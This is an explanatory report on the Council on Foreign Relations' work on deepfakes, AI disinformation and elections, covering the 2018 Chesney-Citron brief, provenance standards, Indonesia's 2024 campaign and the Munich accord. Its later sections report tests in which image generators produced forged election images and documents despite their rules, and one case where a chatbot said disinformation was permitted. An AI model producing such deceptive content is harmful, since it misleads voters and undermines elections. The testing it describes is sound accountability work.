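# Deepfakes, AI Disinformation and Elections: The Work of the Council on Foreign Relations' Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program

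## The program and its 2018 brief on deepfakes

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is an American think tank and membership organisation founded in 1921 that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Its more than eighty full-time and adjunct fellows study the world's regions and the main questions of foreign policy. Under its statement of principles, *Living Our Values*, CFR takes no institutional positions on policy and accepts no money from foreign governments. Companies may join as members but may not pay for research projects. A CFR publication therefore expresses only the opinion of whoever signed it.

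The Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) studies cyber threats, AI governance and how governments and technology companies deal with each other. CFR's *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* page lists four experts. The director, Adam Segal, led work on US international cyberspace policy at the State Department from April 2023 to June 2024, according to MIT's *Adam Segal Session Overview*. Kat Duffy, a senior fellow, came to CFR from the Atlantic Council after a career largely in digital rights. By October 2026 she also directed LEAD AI, a CFR initiative that brings together executives, engineers, officials and civil society groups to consider how organisations use AI. The MacArthur Foundation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors and the Hewlett Foundation fund LEAD AI, according to CFR's *LEAD AI* page.

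The program's staff publish in several places. Net Politics, a blog that Segal started in October 2014, carries short commentary by staff and guests. Cyber Briefs are memos with concrete recommendations, and outsiders have written them from the beginning. Segal's *Launch of the Cyber Brief Series* introduced the first, by Henry Farrell, a political scientist at George Washington University. Staff also speak at CFR's public meetings and on its podcasts. Duffy, for example, discussed American regulation of AI in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence, With Kat Duffy* (2024), an episode of The President's Inbox.

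Much of this work concerns deepfakes, which are realistic audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Anyone can make one, for any purpose. An influence operation is an organised effort, usually by a foreign state or its agents, to shape what voters, candidates or parties think and do, and deepfakes are one possible tool. Election interference is a narrower term for covert efforts to disrupt the running of an election or the counting of votes. A forged recording of a candidate sneering at pensioners is an example of influence, while one of an election official announcing that the polling stations have closed comes close to interference. Officials and commentators often use "interference" for both, most famously about Russia's conduct in 2016, much of which consisted of propaganda and leaked emails. The difference matters for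 remedies, because securing the vote count does not counter attempts to sway voters' opinions.

### Why deepfakes looked new in 2018

On 16 October 2018 the program published *Disinformation on Steroids*, a Cyber Brief on deepfakes. Its authors, Robert Chesney of the University of Texas and Danielle Citron of the University of Maryland, were law professors from outside CFR. In *New Cyber Brief*, Segal presented it as the program's publication, but the views are the authors' own.

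Chesney and Citron acknowledged that forgery was not new. Film studios and governments could already make reasonably convincing fakes, such as the digital Peter Cushing in the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One*. But they expected many more people to gain that ability, and they pointed to the generative adversarial network, or GAN, a method that trains two algorithms against each other. One generates synthetic samples and the other classifies samples as real or synthetic. Each improves in response to the other's mistakes until the fakes closely resemble the genuine recordings in the training data. Academics were developing the method in public and companies were adopting it, so Chesney and Citron expected cheap tools and forgers for hire to appear soon.

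That forecast came true, although most image and video generators have since switched from GANs to other designs. By July 2026, TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026), an industry coalition. Many of these items may not depict a real person, but forgers now need far less skill and money.

Chesney and Citron also argued that newspapers and broadcasters, which check at least some of what they carry, were losing influence to social media, where anyone can reach a large audience. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, two-thirds of Americans said they got at least some of their news from social media. Chesney and Citron expected salacious fakes to spread especially well there.

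The brief's best-known scenario is a plausible clip of a candidate "uttering despicable things" that appears twenty-four hours before an election. According to the brief, such a clip could control the outcome. The timing matters most, because a campaign has no time to establish the truth and journalists have no time to report it. But enough people must also see the clip, believe it and change their vote (or stay at home) to exceed the margin of victory, and voters who have already settled on a candidate are hard to move. The brief doesn't estimate any of these quantities. It establishes that such a fake is possible, but not how likely it is. Something close to a test of this scenario occurred in Slovakia in 2023, when a faked audio recording circulated just before a parliamentary election.

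The brief also describes imagined scenarios in diplomacy and war: a recording of Donald Trump privately promising Vladimir Putin that the United States would not defend certain NATO allies, a video of an Israeli soldier committing an atrocity against a Palestinian child, and a European official offering up farm subsidies on the eve of trade talks. Its one real precedent is the 2017 operation against Qatar, in which somebody attributed pro-Iranian remarks to the country's emir. The brief cites this case to show how much damage a fabrication can do. The case also slightly weakens the brief's argument, because the operation needed no convincing audio or video. If a crude forgery can set off a diplomatic crisis, realism adds less harm than the brief's title suggests.

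Chesney and Citron's most original point is their suspicion that the most harmful deepfakes might be ones the public never sees. A foreign intelligence service could show a forged recording to a minister or negotiator who lacks good detection tools, and ruin a rival's reputation with that one person. If they are right, nothing social media companies do will help, and researchers who count viral fakes will miss the worst cases. The suspicion is also very hard to check, because counts of public deepfakes can neither support nor refute it.

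### Detection and provenance

The brief promises no complete cure and names the weakness of nearly every remedy it discusses, which makes it easier to test than most policy papers. Its election-eve scenario also provides a standard for judging remedies, because a remedy for a fake that appears a day before the vote has to work within hours.

Chesney and Citron wanted to strengthen detection research at the National Science Foundation and at DARPA and IARPA, which fund speculative research for the US military and intelligence services. They admitted that detection lagged behind forgery, and that even a good detector would achieve little unless the large platforms ran it on what their users post. Meanwhile, they wanted platforms to flag suspect material, warn users, take down known deepfakes and share copies with one another to stop reposting, as companies already did with images of child sexual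 abuse.

Sharing of this kind typically relies on fingerprinting. Software reduces a file to a short code that survives cropping or compression, then compares the code with a list of known items. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that fingerprinting cannot deliver high-confidence verification and is expensive at scale, though it helps investigators who examine an important file by hand. They give AI-based detectors only a complementary role. After eight years of research, detection is still not the screen that the brief's authors hoped for, and a list of known fakes cannot catch a new one, which is what a forger would release on the eve of a vote.

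Digital provenance is an alternative to detecting forgeries. A device attaches data to a recording that shows where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. For this to have a broad effect, Chesney and Citron thought, manufacturers would have to build the technology into all recording devices, and platforms would have to use it when they screen content. Chesney and Citron expected neither, and wrote that there was "little reason to expect convergence on a common standard".

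The brief was too pessimistic about convergence on a common standard, which arrived little more than three years later. Microsoft and other companies founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021, and the coalition published version 1.0 of its standard in January 2022. Under the standard, software or a camera attaches a record of a file's origin and edits, called a manifest, and signs it cryptographically so that tampering invalidates the signature. C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications, and in late 2025 it began a program that checks whether products apply the standard properly. Version 2.3 extends the standard to live video.

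It has held up better on adoption. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) recounts that Leica and Nikon began adding C2PA support in 2022 and that Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, however, attached the data only to pictures with AI edits, not to the untouched photographs a journalist would want to authenticate. TikTok's 3 billion labels don't measure the standard's reach, because they came from a mixture of C2PA data, invisible watermarks, TikTok's own labelling tools and the education of creators.

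In September 2026 Apple introduced its own system, Reference Image, an opt-in camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max (Apple, 2026). Gregory (2026) explains the design in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* He has worked on such tools for more than a decade with the human rights group WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Each camera sensor generates a secret key on the factory line and never releases it. In Reference mode, the sensor signs the raw data and the earliest time the picture could have been taken before any software processes the pixels. The phone's security chip signs the accompanying details, and a second timestamp, added soon afterwards, sets the latest possible time. If the owner later wants proof, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the result. The owner can then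 compare this "digital negative" with the edited photograph to see what has changed.

Gregory considers this the most reliable method yet for showing that a photograph records reality. It also divides the field by shifting trust from C2PA to Apple, according to the headline of InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). At launch the feature was unavailable in China, and owners in the European Union could view reference images but not take them. Reference Image authenticates photographs, whereas nearly all the brief's scenarios involve sound or video. Software developers cited by InfoQ also pointed out that someone can photograph a fake on a screen, and the sensor will sign the resulting photograph.

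Valid provenance data shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. Young and colleagues stress that it does not make the content true, so viewers must still decide whether to trust the signer. Missing data does not make a recording false either, since most genuine footage will carry none for years to come, but a campaign that wants to disown an awkward video will be able to point to its absence.

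Chesney and Citron considered whether Congress might compel companies to adopt provenance technology. They worried that this would be an unprecedented intervention in the market for these products, and that lawmakers would favor one technology while the field was still changing. Governments have since begun to compel companies anyway, with Europe in the lead. Young and colleagues expected laws taking effect in 2026 to require widespread use of provenance or similar methods, and Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes EU rules that led the AI company Anthropic to watermark its models' text. Masnick writes mainly about the loss of anonymity, a drawback that the brief does not connect with provenance. He cites a WITNESS report's example of a filmmaker whose editing software asks for her name, email address and country when she installs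 it. If such details travel with her footage, they could expose her when she passes it to reporters in confidence. Apple's design avoids part of this danger because it needs no location data and puts the same signature on every finished image.

### Platforms, sanctions and cyber operations

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online companies, with a few exceptions, from liability for what their users post. Chesney and Citron suggested that Congress could make this protection conditional on reasonable efforts to find and remove harmful falsified content, at upload or after a complaint. They expected strong resistance from the companies and from critics who doubt that anyone can screen political material without political bias. The critics' objection seems harder to answer. A platform that could be sued for leaving a fake up, but not for taking a genuine video down,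 has a strong incentive to remove whatever a candidate's lawyers complain about. This would give candidates a way to censor genuine videos on the last day of a campaign.

Congress had not adopted the idea by the end of 2025. The closest it came was the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which gives platforms forty-eight hours to remove intimate images, real or AI-made, after the person shown reports that they were posted without consent. The Act follows the brief's notice-and-removal model for one kind of deepfake but does not amend Section 230. It covers political deepfakes only if they are sexual, and even then forty-eight hours would be too long for a clip released on the eve of an election.

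Platform liability and ordinary criminal law do not reach a forger in another country, whom the authorities often cannot identify. The brief therefore recommends economic sanctions against foreign states. The United States had used them sparingly after 2016. Chesney and Citron wanted the government to announce that it would impose them whenever a foreign power tried to distort an American election, with a particularly strong response to deepfakes. The government already had the legal means to do so, because President Trump had signed Executive Order 13848, on sanctions for foreign interference in elections, a month before the brief appeared.

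The Treasury used that order on 31 December 2024 to sanction the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow and its director, as well as the Cognitive Design Production Center, a subsidiary of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to the Treasury, Russian military intelligence directed and helped to fund the Moscow centre, which used generative AI to produce disinformation for a network of imitation news sites and manipulated a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate. The sanctions were close to what the 2018 brief had recommended, including in their emphasis on fabricated material. The Treasury referred to attempts to "interfere", though most of what it described was influence. The sanctions came eight weeks after the vote. They freeze assets within American reach and bar Americans from doing business with the target, which may mean little to an organisation in Moscow that has no such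 assets. Any benefit must come from deterring future operations, which is hard to measure because deterred operations cannot be observed.

Cyber operations can work faster. Chesney and Citron note that the defence authorisation act of 2018 had clarified the power of US Cyber Command, the military's arm for computer warfare, to disrupt hostile information campaigns. *The Washington Post* reported in February 2019 that Cyber Command had cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind much of the 2016 propaganda on social media, on the day of the November 2018 midterm elections. This is the only government tool fast enough for the twenty-four-hour problem, but it requires knowing beforehand who the forger is and where the forger works. Chesney and Citron reserve it for sufficiently serious provocations. They say less about its drawbacks than about those of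 any other remedy, though retaliation is an obvious risk.

### Alibis, awareness and the liar's dividend

The brief's most unusual proposal is life-logging. Politicians and others with reputations to protect would wear small cameras, much as police officers do, and keep the recordings in authenticated storage. If a fake appeared, they could prove where they had been and what they had said, and platforms could check the alibi quickly. The brief acknowledges that this means more surveillance and that some people would have to choose between their privacy and their reputations. It does not mention that the cameras would also record the people the wearers meet, who did not make that choice. The recordings would also have gaps, because no one wears a camera everywhere, and a forger could set a fake in an unrecorded hour.

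Life-logging has not become a normal precaution in politics. Provenance tools now offer a small part of it, since a signed photograph with reliable timestamps can show that a particular camera captured a scene at a particular time, but not what a candidate did for the rest of the day. The brief also favors recording place as well as time, while designers like Apple's leave location out to protect the user.

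The last remedy, public awareness, is the cheapest and the one that troubled Chesney and Citron most. People who know that deepfakes exist will be slower to believe any recording, true or false, so a politician caught on a genuine tape can tell them that it is fake. Chesney and Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend. The liar can rely on the general doubt created by other people's forgeries and warnings, without having to forge or prove anything. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, tried a defence of this kind in 2024 when he blamed AI for damaging reports about him. Chesney and Citron thought that a campaign of warnings would "pour fuel on that fire", but recommended telling the public anyway.

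The recommendation is defensible, but it depends on an unstated comparison between the fakes that warnings would defeat and the true recordings they would discredit. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno later measured part of the discrediting effect in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). They showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed in some cases by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when the evidence was a written report but did little when it was video. That is reassuring given the fears of 2018, but the surveys took place before convincing AI video was common, and easily made forgeries may reduce the special credibility of video.

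Young and colleagues warn that provenance signals, which were meant to shrink the liar's dividend by proving the origin of authentic recordings, can be manipulated to make authentic content appear synthetic, or synthetic content authentic. They call this a reversal attack. For example, a campaign worker could take a genuine, embarrassing photograph of the candidate, alter a patch of sky with an AI editor, and post the result. The file would then carry an accurate notice that AI had modified it, which the candidate could use to cast doubt on the photograph. Among other remedies, Young and colleagues propose that verification sites show which part of an image has changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original, so that viewers can see that only the sky was edited.

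## Indonesia's 2024 election and the companies' rules on political AI

The most prominent use of AI in Indonesia's presidential election of 14 February 2024 was a cartoon that a candidate's own campaign put on billboards, whereas the 2018 brief had imagined a forger working in secret against a candidate. The American company whose tool produced the cartoon forbade political campaigning in its terms of service. Hours before the polls opened, Duffy (2024) asked in *AI in Context* why such rules made so little difference. Most of the facts come from Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024), for which reporters interviewed 26 people, including political advisers, technology executives and artists.

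### The Prabowo campaign

Prabowo Subianto, the 72-year-old defence minister, once commanded Indonesia's special forces. The military dismissed him in the late 1990s amid allegations of human rights abuses, which he has always denied. He had run for president twice as a fiery nationalist and lost both times. In 2024 his campaign recast him as *gemoy* (slang for cute and cuddly), which Duffy renders as "cuddly grandpa".

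The emblem of Prabowo's campaign was a chubby-cheeked avatar that made Korean-style finger hearts and cradled his cat, Bobby. Artists made it with the image generator Midjourney, an example of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request). Supporters could use a campaign app to put themselves in AI-made scenes with the candidate. About half of Indonesia's 205 million voters were under 40, and millions had not been born when the military dismissed Prabowo.

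Campaigns also used AI in less visible ways. Prabowo's volunteer organisation launched a platform that helped 15,000 "cyber troop" members follow online opinion and share AI art. Its coordinator told Reuters that the platform ran partly on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The rival campaigns of Anies Baswedan and Ganjar Pranowo also used OpenAI's models, one for a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about policy and the other for a dashboard that predicted talking points. A consultant, Yose Rizal, said he had sold an app, Pemilu.AI, to 700 legislative candidates, but Reuters could not confirm the figure. The app combined demographic data with material from news sites and social media, and used OpenAI's models to write speeches and slogans for a particular constituency.

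### Why the rules did not stop it

Midjourney's terms barred users from generating images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election's outcome. OpenAI's rules, updated on 10 January 2024, prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including material aimed at specific demographic groups. Google's rules for its Bard chatbot banned misinformation but not campaigning or lobbying. Rizal was already testing a version of Pemilu.AI on Google's AI. The same campaign activity could therefore break one supplier's rules and comply with another's.

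Duffy argued that no company could truly prevent people from using its tools in ways that violated its policies. Companies could not foresee what millions of people would do with a new tool. They also needed revenue, and a Google search for Midjourney and political campaigns returned advertisements for services that would help customers use Midjourney in campaigns. Duffy also argued that no digital platform had ever enforced its policies equitably across the world.

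The Indonesian evidence also suggests that these rules were hard to enforce because they concerned the user's purpose, which software cannot easily detect. Lusi Yulistia, one of the artists the campaign commissioned, said she used Midjourney only to give an original photograph a certain theme. A fan or a satirist might make the same request. The purpose is even harder to establish when a candidate uses an AI company's model through another firm's app. Rizal maintained that Pemilu.AI did not create political campaigns but supported candidates' decisions. OpenAI said its initial review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in the election, although nine senior campaign staffers told Reuters that many of the tools used in the election ran on OpenAI's technology. Duffy thought OpenAI probably did not know how people were using its models.

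Rules about content are easier to enforce because a filter can recognise a famous name. In the month before the US election of November 2024, OpenAI refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the two main parties' candidates (Greene et al., 2025), though that figure doesn't include requests that got through. Midjourney had promised to block images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, obtained misleading pictures of them in half its tests (*Fake Image Factories II*, 2024). Duffy's claim holds well for a ban on campaigning but less well for a ban on depicting particular people, where much depends on how hard the company tries.

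Duffy sees value even in rules that companies cannot enforce, because voluntary policies help a society work out what it will accept. Duffy wants investigative reporters and independent researchers to test these policies, along with local journalists, content moderators and electoral authorities who understand the context. The post also calls for "accountability measures" but does not say what should happen to a company that fails to enforce its rules. Reuters had exposed the apparent breach six days before the vote, and Midjourney did not answer its questions. Publicity alone seems a weak sanction against a company that most Indonesian voters had no reason to think about.

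### An open fake made for a candidate

Most of the remedies in the 2018 brief also don't apply to the cartoon. Sanctions are for foreign states, and this was a domestic campaign. Detection and provenance data can show that AI made a picture, but nobody mistook the avatar for a photograph. It didn't attribute false statements to Prabowo, and he wasn't its victim. The objection is that it made voters forget his alarming record, but flattering portraits and campaign biographies serve the same purpose.

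Duffy concedes that many people would see nothing wrong with a cartoon, and asks whether a lifelike avatar, such as the one Imran Khan's campaign used in Pakistan, would be worse. The same question has since come up in the United States, where Andrew Cuomo's campaign published an AI-made video of the candidate. Robinson writes in *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself* that the video was not meant to fool anyone. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former content moderation specialist, objected in the same piece that such videos make the technique seem normal before somebody uses it maliciously.

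Disclosure is the usual response to open uses of AI. CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Enters the Political Arena*, a Net Politics post of May 2023, discussed a Republican advertisement that openly used AI-generated pictures to depict an imagined second Biden term. In response to the advertisement, Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act, which would have required political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content. The bill expired without passing. The post also pointed out a weakness of labels, citing a fake video of Biden reintroducing the draft. The video began with a caption explaining that it was AI-generated, but the caption was lost as people shared it.

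During Indonesia's 2024 election, Golkar, a party backing Prabowo, released videos, marked as AI-generated, in which the long-dead ruler Suharto urged people to vote for its candidates. Nuurrianti Jalli and Maria Monica Wihardja report in Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that 14.5 per cent of respondents in a later survey nevertheless believed the speech was authentic. A label might have helped some of those people, but admirers of the Prabowo cartoon already knew it was AI-generated.

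On 2 January 2025, Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled that candidates must campaign with original, recent pictures of themselves that they have not "excessively" manipulated with AI (*Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023*, 2025). The judges reasoned that heavily altered pictures can lead people to vote against their true preferences. The ruling covers a candidate's open use of AI in a domestic campaign, which the companies' rules on deception do not. But it applies only to pictures, although the petitioner had asked for it to cover voices too, and election officials must decide how much manipulation is excessive. A smoothed portrait that passes for a photograph is an obvious target, but a cartoon is a less certain one because it isn't presented as the candidate's real appearance.

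### What is known about the effect on the vote

Prabowo won by a landslide, and there is some evidence that the rebranding appealed to young voters. A 19-year-old shopkeeper told Reuters that she supported him mainly because he was *gemoy*. In a January poll by Indikator Politik, he had the support of more than 60 per cent of Generation Z voters, compared with 42 per cent of millennials. TikTok posts tagged with his name had about 19 billion views, though that total includes repeat views and posts without the avatar.

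None of this isolates the effect of AI. Prabowo already led by 20 points and had the implicit backing of the popular outgoing president, Joko Widodo, whose son was Prabowo's running mate. Marcus Mietzner, a political scientist at the Australian National University who interviewed key actors, argues that Widodo mobilised state resources to secure their victory. Even if the *gemoy* image won votes, a human illustrator could have drawn a chubby general with a cat. AI made such pictures faster and cheaper to produce and let supporters make their own, but no study has measured how many votes this won.

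Jalli and Wihardja have better data on deepfakes, from a survey in which the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia interviewed Indonesians face to face and played the clips to every respondent. Nineteen per cent had already seen a fake video of Prabowo speaking Arabic, which would have raised his standing with Muslim voters, and 28 per cent believed he had given the speech. Twenty-three per cent had already heard a fake recording of a party chairman scolding Anies, and 18 per cent believed it was real. People inclined to vote for Anies were less likely to believe the recording. This suggests that such fakes mostly confirm existing loyalties, which would limit how many votes they change, but the survey did not measure voting. Jalli and Wihardja think the influence of the cartoons is even harder to judge.

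### Unequal protection

Two months before the Indonesian vote, Duffy discussed the companies' wider record on a CFR podcast, *The Year of AI and Elections* (2023). The other guest, Yoel Roth, was a visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania who had led trust and safety at Twitter, the team that writes and enforces the platform's rules on what users may post.

Duffy argued that what people see depends on the platform they use, and that platforms share neither standards nor resources. According to the Net Politics post, in the same year Meta banned deepfakes but declined to fact-check politicians, while TikTok banned deepfakes of private individuals but allowed many of public figures. Platforms also neglect countries that matter little to their business. The US government and independent researchers had often alerted them to problems there, and Duffy feared that partisan attacks on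 researchers were endangering this cooperation.

Roth was more concerned about staff. Companies had cut their trust and safety teams in 2023, and the work is slow. Roth recalled a rumour in India that the paint marking voters' fingers contained pig's blood, apparently meant to keep Muslims from the polls. Twitter attached fact checks to some posts and removed others, but specialists had to judge each claim. Roth expected smaller teams to face thousands of such claims in some seventy elections at once. The companies would concentrate on the United States, where regulators and advertisers pressed them hardest. American voters would therefore get the "best case scenario", while voters in India, Southeast Asia and Latin America would get much less.

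The companies' conduct over the following year fits that prediction. OpenAI first enforced its campaigning ban in January 2024, against the developer of a chatbot for Dean Phillips, an American presidential candidate. The quarter of a million requests it refused and Midjourney's promise to block candidates' images also concerned American politicians. These are only a few cases, and an American company may notice breaches in the United States more easily.

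Although Indonesian voters had less protection, three election watchers told Reuters they had seen no large-scale use of AI for disinformation, and a co-founder of Mafindo, a fact-checking organisation, thought there was less disinformation than in 2019. American voters also lost one of their advantages when Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States while keeping it, at that point, abroad. Roth had assumed that political pressure in Washington would lead companies to moderate more, but it can also lead them to moderate less.

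### The Munich accord

On 16 February 2024, two days after Indonesia voted, twenty technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference. They promised "reasonable precautions" against AI content that deceives voters, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and X signed, as did ElevenLabs, whose voice software Golkar had used for its Suharto videos. Midjourney did not sign. The number of signatories later grew to 27, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*.

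The signatories emphasised detection, labelling and public education over removal. Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) attributes this to the industry's reluctance to police political content. The pledges covered only content meant to deceive, so they would not have required companies to act against the Prabowo cartoon. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute in New York, called the eight pledges "entirely unenforceable".

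Little is known about whether the accord changed what companies did. The signatories described their own work from February to September 2024 in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*. Adobe's entry begins with its role in founding C2PA, three years before the accord. In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated the companies on such reports. It says it accepted their claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information, so its ratings measure only how fully the companies reported their work.

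### Making and hosting political AI content in 2026

The big AI companies have different rules about political campaigning. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies still prohibited campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had dropped a similar blanket ban two months earlier, and now forbids deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters. Anthropic's rule is easier to enforce, but it would permit an avatar like Prabowo's.

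Campaigns have continued to use generative AI. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that the chatbots American campaigns increasingly use may give voters false information or promises that the candidate does not endorse. Prabowo's team had a mild form of this problem in December 2023, when it withdrew a chatbot that described Indonesia's state ideology as having seven principles instead of five.

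Rules on deceptive images have had mixed results. In a Brennan Center study that ran from February to August 2026, every tool tested produced convincing false election content, although the chatbots reliably rejected election myths in conversation. The center repeated its image tests on six generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one company, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered such requests with obvious cartoons (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI produced a forged official document that it had refused to make in April. The title of the October analysis somewhat overstates these results, since two models had become more permissive and one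 stricter.

OpenAI's improvement may also be narrow. Days later the news-rating company NewsGuard reported in *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that OpenAI's new image generator had made false images about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases. The Brennan Center had asked mainly for scenes of election fraud and forged documents, so OpenAI could have a safeguard against those but only a weak one against false images about candidates. Elon Musk's AI company may have no rule against election disinformation for its chatbot, Grok, which told the Brennan testers that "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities". A chatbot is an unreliable guide to its maker's policies, but X, the platform that hosts Grok, had signed the Munich accord.

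California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires companies to attach provenance data to the images their systems generate and to offer the public free detection tools. The Brennan Center tested chatbots again after the law took effect, and they still failed to recognise AI-generated images. Most of them do not check for provenance data, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026). A voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may therefore get the wrong answer even when the file's data identifies it as AI-generated.

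## The 2024 election year: forecasts, foreign campaigns and measured effects

More than seventy countries held national elections in 2024, and CFR's speakers had begun forecasting AI's effects on them in 2023. On the CFR podcast with Roth in December 2023, Duffy said generative AI mattered because of its speed, scale and low cost. Convincing fake video had once taken training and money, but Duffy expected it to be available soon "for like $1.99 in an app store". Duffy thought bad information did the most harm when it made people distrust the voting process, because people who doubt their vote was counted will also doubt that they live in a democracy.

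Roth was less sure about persuasion. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had found that AI-written propaganda could in some circumstances persuade people better than propaganda written by humans. But Roth said nobody yet knew whether AI would be better than human propagandists at changing what voters believe and do. Roth also worried about data voids, which are subjects with little reliable information online yet. A chatbot would quickly fill them with fluent text that might be false.

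In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Impact on the 2024 U.S. Elections, With Jessica Brandt* (2023), Jessica Brandt, then at the Brookings Institution and now a CFR senior fellow, had made a forecast closer to Duffy's. Brandt expected journalists to debunk fake videos of presidential candidates very quickly, and was more concerned about a forged phone call in which a local election official seems to admit to malpractice. Brandt thought the biggest effect would be "nihilism about the truth".

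### Duffy's "sociological" argument

Five weeks before the American vote, Duffy told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Virtual Public Forum on Election 2024* (2024), held jointly with Brookings, that the greatest threats were "sociological" rather than technological. Duffy argued that families and schools, let alone states, do not agree on which uses of generative AI are acceptable. In North Carolina, a political group was running AI-made parodies of a candidate with about fourteen fingers, which nobody could mistake for real. In Indiana, a Republican candidate's advertisement altered the signs at an opponent's rally to show a false message about gas stoves. State law required disclosure, but the campaign added it only afterwards. Duffy doubted that disclosure would help much, since researchers do not fully understand how people absorb an image they know to be altered.

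This uncertainty helps liars. Duffy's example was Mark Robinson, the North Carolina candidate who blamed AI after reporters linked him to years of offensive posts under a single username on several websites. Duffy found this implausible because a forger would have had to plant posts on different platforms over decades. She argued that a few years earlier people would have asked what the posts revealed about Robinson, but now they debated whether he had written them and never got to whether he was fit for office.

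Robinson sought the liar's dividend, with little visible benefit. He lost by almost fifteen points, but he had been trailing before the posts came to light, so the result does not show how many supporters his denial kept. It may have kept some, because the evidence against him was written, and Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that such denials work best against written evidence.

Duffy's final argument was that news of deepfakes, hackers and foreign plots was feeding a fear that the facts did not justify. Duffy saw no evidence that the 2024 election would be any less secure than earlier ones. Yet in a poll Duffy cited by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, only 37 per cent of Americans said they would have a lot of trust in the result whoever won. Among Harris's supporters, 60 per cent would trust it a lot if she lost, compared with 21 per cent of Trump's supporters if he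 lost.

The gap between the two camps is hard to explain this way, because both had heard the same news about AI. Trump's insistence that Democrats stole the 2020 election is a better explanation. After he won in 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 88 per cent of voters thought officials had run the elections well, up from 59 per cent in 2020. Among Trump's voters the figure rose from 21 to 93 per cent, even though deepfakes had become easier to make in those four years. Duffy was right that the trouble was not mainly technological, but it seems to have depended less on unease about new tools than on whether the losing candidate accepted the result.

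### Two sets of remedies

Duffy's advice for the remaining weeks was mostly about voting itself. Election observers around the world have found that much of people's confidence in a result comes from their own experience of voting. Duffy therefore urged the audience to volunteer at polling places, which should be well staffed, friendly and safe. Social media companies could tell people where and when to vote, a service that has wide public support. Officials should also produce results faster, because conspiracy theories grow while people wait for a clear winner. These measures don't depend on detecting deepfakes and would also help against rumours spread without AI.

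Duffy considered audio deepfakes the greatest risk in the last week of the campaign because listeners have the fewest clues for judging them, with no hands or shadows to inspect. Duffy wanted journalists to report facts, not rumours, because people soon come to believe a rumour that the press repeats.

Elaine Kamarck of Brookings, the other speaker, gave nearly the opposite advice. Kamarck wanted to "flood the airwaves with truth" and praised Michigan's secretary of state for stamping a false claim "false" and recirculating it. The research favours Kamarck on this point, at least for officials. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's 2025 review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites studies in which fact-checks reliably corrected false beliefs but hardly changed how people felt about a candidate or meant to vote. Correcting beliefs is enough for an official responding to a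 false story about ballots, but a slandered candidate also needs to change people's feelings and voting intentions.

Duffy also recommended prebunking, which means teaching people to recognise manipulative content before they meet it. For example, they would learn to check a post elsewhere if it makes them feel sudden outrage or shock. Duffy said other countries had shown that this works. However, a meta-analysis cited in Simon and Altay's review, covering 194,000 people in 40 countries, found that people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Lessons that only make people warier would add to that scepticism, since true news can also provoke outrage.

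Kamarck and Duffy differed about whom to pursue in the longer term. Kamarck would prosecute and sue the people responsible, as the parents of murdered schoolchildren sued the broadcaster Alex Jones, and would make social media companies register users' real names so that the authorities could find offenders. Kamarck also favoured regulating AI companies and auditing their algorithms. Duffy pointed out that many producers are commercial content farms on the border of Thailand and Myanmar, or in Latin America and Africa, where American police cannot simply arrest them. These farms have no political motive and publish whatever earns clicks. Duffy wanted scrutiny of the revenue models that pay them, and free, shared safety tools that would let companies warn each other about an operator active on fifty platforms at once.

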